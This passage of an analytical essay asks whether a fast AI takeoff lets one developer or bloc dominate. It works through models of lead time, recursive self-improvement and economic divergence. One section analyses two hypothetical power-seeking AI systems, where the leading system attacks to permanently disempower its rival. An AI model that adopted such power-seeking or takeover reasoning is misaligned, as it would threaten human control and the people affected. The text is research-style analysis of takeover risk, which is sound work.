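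The strength of this reply depends on what "nearly" means. If the leader's systems are twice as capable, rivals who outnumber it and have more factories and soldiers could plausibly hold out. If they are 8,000 times as capable, it helps rivals little to be only three months behind, because the leader can act in that time. A twofold advantage could still be enough for the leader to dominate if attack is much easier than defence, as Sotala argued.

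Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. The two disagree more about whether a fast takeoff is likely than about what it would do. Similarly, Grace noticed that many readers who doubted that one project would dictate the future did so because they doubted that any project could overtake the world within a month.

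### Estimates of how fast it could go

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI fully automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and progress could accelerate without any new hardware. Training runs and experiments take time and computing power, which could prevent this acceleration, but Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always made both more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. A follow-up, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the pace of progress, which depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research, the efficiency lost when many AI workers work in parallel, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. The limits matter for dominance because if the leader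 soon reached them, a follower could reach the same level a little later.

Newer estimates show where the present falls in the table above. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given result takes) has roughly tripled each year. Multiplied together, these imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling in slightly over three months. A three-month lead therefore currently amounts to slightly less than a factor of two in effective compute.

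They also report an August 2025 survey on the chance that this growth rate would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. If it did triple, a three-month lead would mean having about seven times as much effective compute as the follower. Effective compute would double weekly only if it grew about fourteen times faster than it does now.

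Power does not rise in proportion to effective compute. By Epoch's estimate of how scores rise with compute, a factor of seven adds about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. For comparison, 16 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from its Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026. A 13-point lead would be a formidable commercial advantage, and perhaps a military one, but it isn't obviously enough to overpower everyone else. The survey is also more than a year old, and more evidence on automated research has appeared since.

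### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. To test for this, they multiply the three effects that make up the feedback loop: how much algorithmic progress comes from extra research effort, how much research effort comes from more capable AI, and how much capability comes from better algorithms. If the product is above one, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below one, the feedback adds to progress, but its effect fades.

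The first effect is about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The product therefore exceeds one if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with no clear benefit 16 index points earlier. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold to meet the threshold. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

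The margin depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate they list puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and they believe the effect has been growing. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

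The main evidence that the loop is getting stronger is Anthropic's figures, mostly from its *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues report from these figures that the lines of code each engineer at Anthropic merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons about AI research, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI's use of AI in research is rising too. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

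These figures mostly measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their models improve as a result. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and spending measures inputs rather than results. The comparison of decisions is more relevant, but it covers only one part of a researcher's job.

Direct tests of what AI agents discover on their own have produced less impressive results so far. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, agents have made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that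 is right, a new model produces a quick burst of improvements and then little more until a better one is available.

The feedback also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research and the growing difficulty of further progress. Even a self-sustaining loop would run slowly if each round had to wait for a long training run. The doubling time, which determines how much advantage a given lead provides, would then stay long.

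An acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all kinds of work, but they warn that if an acceleration becomes self-sustaining, even small differences in technical skill between developers could create large gaps in power. A narrow acceleration would put the leader far ahead in AI research, and possibly in hacking, while its rivals kept up in most of the other skills needed to run an economy or fight a war. Below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a leader can't pull away through automated research alone, because it has to keep adding chips and staff, which its rivals can also do.

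## Whether the head start matters more than speed

Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. *The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that the length of the takeoff doesn't matter. If the follower goes through the same takeoff as the leader, only later, a longer takeoff delays the leader's attack and the follower's defence equally, so the outcome depends on how far behind the follower is and how long attack and defence take.

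### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two power-seeking AI systems, one of which appears before the other. They use "takeoff" in an unusual sense, for the period that starts when a system comes into existence and ends when it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. A system can finish this takeoff before it is superintelligent. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

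- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, which is the same for both systems.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first system the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can attack at TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

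TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the follower is 15 days behind. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the leader can attack on day 40, but the follower's defence is ready on day 28. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the leader can attack on day 1,030, and the defence is ready on day 1,018. In both cases the defence is ready 12 days before the leader can attack, so the outcome is multipolar.

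If a follower takes as long to build a defence as the leader takes to build an attack, the follower loses because it starts later. It survives only if the defence takes less time to build than the attack, and the time saved is greater than the follower's lag.

The model makes eight assumptions. There are only two systems, and both know which of them is ahead. The leader always attacks and the other always defends, each as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if the target has not finished its defence and fails otherwise, so a more capable leader gains nothing unless it also acts sooner. There is only one round, neither system knows what the other has chosen, and they can't avoid the conflict by making a deal.

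### Estimating the chance of a single winner

Nobody knows the three times that remain, but a forecaster may have views about which is longest. The leader is certain to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because it attacks before the follower has finished takeoff. It is also certain to win if defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time:

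| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 70% | One winner |
| LT, DT, AT | 20% | One winner |
| DT, AT, LT | 1% | One winner |
| DT, LT, AT | 1% | One winner |
| AT, LT, DT | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| AT, DT, LT | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 92%, which is a lower bound because the lag plus the defence time may exceed the attack time in the last two rows too. The figure follows almost entirely from the expectation that lags last months and attacks take days.

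A forecaster can also give each time a probability distribution. In one of the paper's examples, all three times are normally distributed, with means of 60 days for the lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, and a single winner is almost certain. In the other, the means are 15, 30 and 3 days, as in the worked example above, and the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. The follower's defence is then ready an average of 12 days before the leader's attack, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

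The two philosophers provisionally think that defence time and the lag will both probably be longer than attack time. Their evidence on defence comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. But if the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, defence may gain the advantage. Capable AI could make such thorough searches practical, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour the attacker. They argue that more developers would shorten the lag by filling the gaps between levels of capability, while unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen it.

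### Whether speed really cancels out

Takeoff time cancels out only if a faster takeoff leaves the other three times unchanged, and it may not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves point out that systems that are very advanced by the end of takeoff would need less time to attack or defend.

Suppose that faster progress divides the attack and defence times by k but leaves the lag alone. The leader now wins if AT/k < LT + DT/k. Multiplying by k and rearranging gives:

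AT − DT < k × LT

Speed now multiplies the head start, so doubling the speed helps the leader exactly as much as doubling the head start. In the worked example, AT − DT is 27 days and the head start is 15 days. The leader wins if the head start multiplied by the speed, k, is more than 27 days, which requires k to be above 1.8. The outcome is therefore multipolar at k = 1, where the product is 15 days, but the leader wins at k = 2, where it is 30.

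If the lag is also divided by k, every term in the condition has the same divisor, so speed cancels out again. The table applies both versions to the example with normal distributions, dividing the means and standard deviations by k.

| Speed (k) | Chance of one winner if the lag is fixed | Chance if the lag shrinks by k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.3% |

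In an intermediate case, the lag shrinks only by the square root of k. Speed still favours the leader, but in the worked example k must exceed 3.24, rather than 1.8, for the leader to win.

Takeoff speed matters only when defence is faster than attack and the leader has some head start. If defence takes longer than attack, any head start is enough at any speed. If defence is faster but the two systems are level, the lag stays zero however large k is.

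One of the paper's own examples shows that speed can change the outcome. The paper suggests limiting the resources that AI systems can use, to make a multipolar outcome more likely. In its example, the attack time is 100, the defence time is 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins because its attack is ready at 100 and the follower's defence at 101. Scarcer resources then lengthen attack and defence by half, to 150 and 75, while the lag stays at 51. The follower's defence is now ready at 126, before the leader's attack at 150. This is the fixed-lag case with k equal to two thirds.

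But they also say that limiting resources would slow AI research in general. If this made the follower take 50% longer to catch up, the lag would grow to 76.5. The defence would be ready at 151.5, and the leader would win after all. So their proposal works only if the lag doesn't grow in proportion.

Attack and defence might also speed up by different amounts. AI might find new attacks quickly while people still had to install the security patches, or software defences might improve while an attack had to wait for factories. In the worked example, if only attack gets faster, the leader wins once k exceeds about 1.7. If only defence gets faster, the leader never wins, because even an instant defence would be ready 15 days before the attack.

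The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. If the follower starts 15 days after the leader but gets through its takeoff ten days faster, perhaps because it takes fewer safety precautions, it finishes only five days behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say it would be easy to give each system its own times, but they keep the simpler version because every extra quantity needs its own estimate.

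### When being more capable improves the odds

Bostrom argued that a late acceleration favours the leader. In the lag-attack-defence model, the shape of the takeoff has no effect, because an attack always succeeds if the rival has no defence and always fails otherwise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative capability.

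In one formula from the economics of conflict, each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of what it spends to what its rival spends. In the simplest version, a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins two thirds of the time. If capability replaces spending in the formula, a fixed three-month lead gives the leader a 54% chance of winning when capability doubles every year, 67% when it doubles every three months, and 89% when it doubles every month. If the lead instead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the chance stays at 54%.

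Another formula uses the difference between the two sides' capabilities instead of the ratio. Under this formula, faster progress can help the leader even if its head start shrinks. If the leader goes from 2 units of capability to 20 while its rival goes from 1 to 10, the leader is still twice as capable, but the gap has grown from 1 unit to 10, which makes the leader much more likely to win.

### Whether the leader would attack

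In the basic model, the leader attacks automatically. In a later version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each system weigh its chances first. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if it thinks its chance of victory is above 60%. With a fixed lag, the leader in the table would hold back at k = 1, where its chance is 0.3%, and attack at k = 2, where its chance is 67%. Speed can therefore affect whether the leader attacks as well as whether it wins.

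The two philosophers expect most leaders to attack, because victory removes a rival that could later overtake them, while failure may lead to little more than lost trade or retaliation. If failure is no worse than holding back, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. They also argue that a follower that attacks first succeeds only if LT + AT < DT. The lag now counts against the attacker, and the leader may strike before the follower is ready.

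Attack is also less attractive when a system doesn't know whether it is ahead, because it has to consider that it may be the follower. Having several rivals makes attack less attractive too, because the leader must divide its resources among the attacks and still beat every rival's defence. This includes the closest rival's, so a long lead over the third developer doesn't help if the second is only days behind.

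### Kokotajlo's case for dominance in a gradual takeoff

In 2019, Kokotajlo used history to estimate how long a lead one actor would need to dominate in a gradual takeoff. He compared countries' strength in war using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910.

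If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough during takeoff. He considers leads of about a year normal between technology projects, so one project might well have a decisive advantage.

The historical comparison probably makes conquest look too easy. An attack can take a long time even for a side that is decades ahead. An army sent back from 1939 would leave behind the economy that supplied it, and the industry of 1910 might not be able to keep its tanks and aircraft running. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Afghanistan and still didn't get the political result it wanted.

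Kokotajlo also uses a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes an innovation or hoards it. Everyone can use published innovations, but only the discoverer can use hoarded ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, its lead in ideas keeps growing.

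He expected leading developers to "go quiet" early in the takeoff, funded by investors, parent companies or governments. He didn't think leaks, or the pressure to sell innovations, would become 10 to 100 times stronger just because research had become that much faster. Britain had failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but he thought a single AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy.

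In his example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. For six months to meet his thirty-year standard, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

### The mistake about clock time

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still holds that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but he acknowledges that he had overlooked that it may also shorten the lead the project has.

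Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas are worth only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 hoarded ideas. We can compare this with the lead it needs, if we assume that dominance takes thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace:

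| | At 30 ideas a year | At 300 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the project has (90 ideas) | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Lead it needs (900 ideas) | 30 years | 3 years |

At either speed, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs. The original argument in effect compared the three-year lead in the first column with the three-year requirement in the second. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

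When a reader suggested that dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than clock time, he answered "Maybe" and said he would like to see data. If the reader is right, faster progress neither helps nor harms a leader whose hoard of ideas stays the same size. The lag-attack-defence model gives the same result when all three times shrink together.

However, the lead in clock time stays the same length if every project uses only its own ideas. Kokotajlo contrasts this with a leader that makes only 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public research, which also helps its rivals.

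Suppose the leader gains 300 ideas a year, of which 270 are public and 30 are its own. The follower gains the same 270 and discovers 27 itself. Over a year, the leader's advantage grows from 90 ideas to 93, but the follower could now gain 93 ideas in less than four months. Before the acceleration, it would have needed about three years.

Even after the correction, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He gives no calculation, but his toy model shows why the share matters. Say the world discovers 300 ideas a year. The leading company finds and hoards 90 of them, its nearest rival hoards 30, and everyone else publishes the remaining 180. The leader then gains 270 usable ideas a year and the rival 210. If the leader starts 90 ideas ahead, it is 270 ahead after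 three years, and its clock-time lead has grown from about five months to about fifteen.

Fifteen months is within his range of 0.3 to 3 years, but it would be enough only if progress were at least about 23 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The result also depends on secrecy. If 60 of the leader's 90 annual discoveries became public, the leader would keep no more discoveries secret each year than its rival, and its lead would stop growing.

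### Whether the lag stays fixed

The effect of speed therefore depends on whether copying accelerates along with research. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to test this. A follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ.

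Dividing this gap by the leader's speed gives the lag, which is (1 − a/ν)/δ. If both developers' research becomes k times as fast, a/ν stays the same, so the lag changes only if δ changes.

Suppose the leader discovers 100 ideas a month and is 600 ideas ahead, which makes the lag six months. The follower discovers 20 a month itself and copies 80, or about 13% of the gap, so it keeps pace. If both then do research twice as fast, there are three possibilities:

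| What the follower copies each month | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The same share of the gap | Grows to 1,200 ideas | Stays at 6 months |
| Twice the share of the gap | Stays at 600 ideas | Falls to 3 months |
| The same number of ideas | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In the last case, the leader gains 200 ideas a month and the follower gains 120. Kokotajlo's original view that leaks would hardly increase is closest to this case if each leak reveals a fixed number of ideas. But a leak of a developer's latest code reveals everything in it, so such leaks would reveal more ideas as research sped up, even if they happened no more often.

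Nobody has measured how faster research affects the speed of copying. Gan estimates that a follower six months behind closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. He derives these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario assumes that the follower would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The figures show how important copying could be, but not whether it would speed up if research did.

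A reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that spying and leaking might not speed up as much as technology, because they depend partly on people and institutions, which change more slowly. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. Still, he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

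The lag can also change for reasons unrelated to copying. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that the leader may hit a bottleneck while others catch up. It adds that even a large gap may have to last for some time before it has any effect. A developer might also lead in one capability and trail in another. If dominance requires many capabilities, as Kokotajlo suggested in reply to another reader, different developers' leads could cancel out.

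The fastest takeoff may be one in which developers share the most. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares closed laboratories, which learn little from each other, with an open network in which one developer's improvements speed up everyone's research. The gaps between the closed laboratories gradually widen, and the first takes about 6.1 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. The open network takes about 2.8 years, although its developers put in less research effort. The parameters are illustrative, so these times aren't forecasts, but the comparison shows that a shorter takeoff needn't give the leader a bigger advantage.

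Cunningham and colleagues found that AI's contribution to AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, so today's lags between developers are weak evidence of what the lags would be during one. If each developer accelerates mainly through its own AI, the lag could stay fixed, and a fast takeoff would make even a short head start much more valuable. If developers accelerate together through shared research, the lag would shrink, and the leader would gain little or nothing from the extra speed.

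## Turning an AI lead into economic dominance

Better AI gives its owner little power until the owner uses it to produce goods, weapons or influence. The least violent route to dominance is to grow so much faster than rivals that they can no longer compete. The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent, because the economies that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence" of this kind. Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND and an essay by Tom Davidson both analyse this route in detail, and speed plays a different role in each.

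### A model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma imagines two blocs, each a country or an alliance, and works out when the leader's early advantages fade and when they grow. He tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, T, is how much more each unit of work produces in the leading bloc because its technology is better.
- The deployment gap, D, is how much further the leader has put AI to work across its economy.
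- The hardware gap, H, is how much more the leader has of the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

In this model, AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. The gaps between leader and follower are measured in logarithms, so adding two gaps multiplies the advantages. If better technology doubles the leader's output per head and wider deployment adds another factor of 1.5, the leader's income becomes three times the follower's once investors have built the factories and machines to match. If they build slowly, the leader's income starts at about 2.2 times the follower's and rises toward three times.

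Three equations give the yearly change in each gap. Here min(D, H) means the smaller of D and H, max(D − H, 0) is the amount by which D exceeds H, if it does, and Y is the income gap:

Change in T = head start + aT + β × min(D, H)

Change in D = head start + bD + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

Change in H = head start + cH + μY

The head-start terms are the leader's advantages from outside causes, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. They last between three months and two years and then fade. After that, the gaps change only through their effects on themselves and each other.

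The numbers a, b and c set how fast each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative number means that the gap shrinks, because the follower copies, imitates or invests. At −0.2, for example, a gap halves in about three and a half years if nothing else affects it. Sytsma always makes b and c negative but lets a be positive. A positive a means that the leader's AI helps it build better AI faster than the follower can catch up, which is how he models an intelligence explosion.

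The other numbers describe how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), and better AI is easier to deploy (ρ). A hardware shortage holds back deployment (τ), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ).

### When the gaps grow

The simplest way for the gaps to grow is for a to be positive, but they can also grow when a is negative if the links between the gaps are strong enough.

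Suppose hardware is plentiful and the deployment gap is 1. What the leader learns from deployment adds β to the technology gap each year, while the follower's copying shrinks it, and the two balance when T = β/|a|. A technology gap of that size adds ρβ/|a| to deployment each year, and imitation removes |b|. The deployment gap therefore grows if ρβ/|a| is more than |b|, or:

βρ > ab

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI until it has bought more chips, so the loop runs through income instead. With fast investment, the gaps then grow if:

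βμ > a(c + μ)

A shortage of hardware can turn growing gaps into shrinking ones. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, a, b and c are all −0.15, and the links are fairly weak (β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, μ = 0.05). With unlimited hardware, the gaps would grow because βρ = 0.08 is greater than ab = 0.0225. With scarce hardware, they shrink because βμ = 0.01 is less than a(c + μ) = 0.015.

In his flywheel case, the links are so strong that scarce hardware only slows the leader down. In this case, a, b and c are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, and μ is 0.1. The equations imply that the gaps would eventually double about once a year with unlimited hardware, but about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. Since the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the leader's advantage, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

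### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges, 500 times for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds of investment. He counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

| Head start | Gaps shrink (fast investment) | Gaps grow, but stay below 100-fold (fast) | 100-fold gap (fast) | 100-fold gap (slow investment) |
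|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About 20% of runs converge whatever the length of the head start, because in this model only the parameters in the three equations determine whether the gaps eventually grow or shrink. By then, the effect of the head start has faded. A longer head start only gets the leader to a given gap sooner, so more runs reach a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

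Growing gaps don't always amount to dominance. In the runs where the gap grows without reaching 100-fold, the leader is on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. By Sytsma's definition, the leader still has a "decisive economic advantage" in these runs, because the follower can't restore the balance.

For two blocs that start level to reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years, however, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reviews estimates that AI will raise GDP by anything from low single digits to over 40% in ten years. If the leader gained 40% and the follower nothing, the leader's relative income would rise 1.4-fold in those ten years, while a steady path to the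 100-fold gap requires a tenfold rise.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) found growth advantages of the necessary size, 25 points or more by 2045, but only where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. Those advantages are relative to a world in which AI remains a tool, not to a rival that is also automating.

### How much of this is due to speed

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive value of *a*, which means that AI progress is self-reinforcing. That share may overstate how necessary self-reinforcing progress is, because Sytsma draws *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes 62.5% of all draws positive. The equations also imply that the gaps never shrink when *a* is positive. At most 37.5% of runs could therefore converge, and the actual figure of about 20% depends as much on the chosen range as on competition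 between blocs.

A better test is to compare how often each kind of run reaches a 100-fold gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive a, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reach it. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) do. Self-reinforcing progress therefore makes a large difference in the model, even after allowing for the range.

These two percentages are a and b in the earlier formula for speed's share of the variance. No survey has measured them. By this estimate, knowing whether progress reinforces itself removes about 49% of the variance in whether the leader becomes 100 times as rich, while knowing the length of the head start removes less than 2%. This would strongly support the view that speed decides the outcome if takeoff speed were the same thing as Sytsma's self-reinforcement parameter.

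It isn't the same thing, as his calculation of the upper limit shows. AI software currently improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, which is a doubling every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards a bloc's general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after copying and imitation:

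0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The calculation multiplies the speed-up by the share that survives copying, and the simulation uses only the product. A threefold speed-up of which a quarter survives gives 0.35, and so does a sixfold speed-up of which only a tenth survives. A high value can therefore mean fast progress, good secrecy or both, and we can't tell from the simulations which of them made the leader dominant.

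The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, it would speed up too, and the gap might grow much less. The parameter stays constant for 20 years, so in effect the leader keeps this advantage throughout, which is closer to an extremely long head start than to a fast takeoff.

An intelligence explosion may also contribute little to some of the 1,942 runs. Sytsma puts every run with a positive a in this group, even when a is barely above zero and the outcome depends mostly on deployment or hardware investment. If a is 0.01, the technology gap would take about 70 years to double on its own.

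### Dominance without self-improving AI

In the model's 82 remaining runs, the leader becomes 100 times as rich even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower. In 80 of them, the main cause is the hardware loop, in which income buys chips, chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The other two depend on the development flywheel alone.

Sytsma attributes this rarity to the narrow conditions that a pure flywheel requires, but the flywheel's basic inequality is easy to satisfy. At the midpoints of his ranges for negative a, βρ is 0.25 and ab is about 0.03. Keeping hardware plentiful while deployment grows is the harder condition, and most leaders in the model run short. After that, how fast they can build data centres matters more than how fast their AI improves.

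These runs take a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 10 years when a is positive. A few runs with positive a take only three years. A slow takeoff would therefore give the follower more time to respond but would not guarantee that it catches up.

AI use already differs greatly between countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that Singapore uses Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and India 0.27 times as much. Use per person is therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore. Use rises with national income, as one would expect if richer economies deploy AI first. However, the figures cover only one company's product, and they are better evidence of a gap between rich and poor countries than of a gap between a leader and its closest rival.

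*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates that closer contest, with a different result. The United States keeps a stable lead over China as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI produces things independently, growth depends mainly on the number and capability of a country's AI agents. China could then narrow the gap, and under some conditions overtake the United States, by running more agents while improving their quality. A follower in Sytsma's model has no comparable way to make up for its lower income, because the richer bloc also builds more hardware.

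### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. A package he calls "full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. It lowers the parameter *a*, weakens learning from deployment, and makes hardware scarcer.

The strong form of the package prevents a 100-fold gap in only 11.5% of the runs with a positive a, compared with 92.8% of the others. A milder approach, which limits the leader's sales in other countries through standards and procurement rules, prevents it in 0.8% of the runs with a positive a and 19.3% of the others. If the strong form begins before the gap reaches fivefold, its success rate in runs with a positive a rises to about a quarter.

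The success rate against self-improving AI is low partly because Sytsma made the measures weak. Strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while the average positive draw is 0.25. Only 12% of the positive draws are below 0.06, so in the rest the leader's progress still reinforces itself afterwards. Measures that stopped the leader's automated research would lower *a* by much more, but they would probably require an agreement with the leader or an attack on it.

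### What the model leaves out

The model has no third countries that could ally with the follower, and neither bloc uses force. Sytsma states that he measures income, not military or political power. A bloc 100 times as rich as its rival might still be unable to coerce it, for instance if the rival could reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons.

He also assumes that AI does what its operators want. A leader that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone, however large its economy. RAND (2026) argues in a later paper that AI's value will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. If these harms grow with deployment, the leader would suffer them first, and the follower might learn from the leader's mistakes.

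Two further simplifications in the model favour the leader. Its parameters never change, so self-reinforcing progress never reaches the limits of what software can do. Catching up also gets no easier as the follower falls further behind, even though the follower would then have much more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier as the gap widened, gaps that grow without limit in the model could settle at a very large but finite size. A gap that large could still mean dominance, but the model would no longer divide sharply into gaps that shrink and gaps that grow forever.

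### Davidson's argument from accelerating growth

Davidson makes a simpler case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But AI that can do mental and physical work would let an economy turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and if each country's growth depended on its own size, the largest would grow fastest.

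He illustrates this with a growth rate proportional to output. An economy that starts at size S then has this output at time t:

S / (1 − kSt)

Take two blocs with 60% and 40% of world output. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, and the first has about 86% of the total. The second can never exceed three times its original size before the first bloc's output becomes infinite. No real economy could follow the formula that far, so what matters is how much growth the larger bloc needs before it dominates:

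| Larger bloc's starting share | Growth it needs to reach 90% of world output |
|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold |

A bare majority is enough in theory, but growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time before so small a lead made much difference. A bloc that starts with 51% could run into physical limits first.

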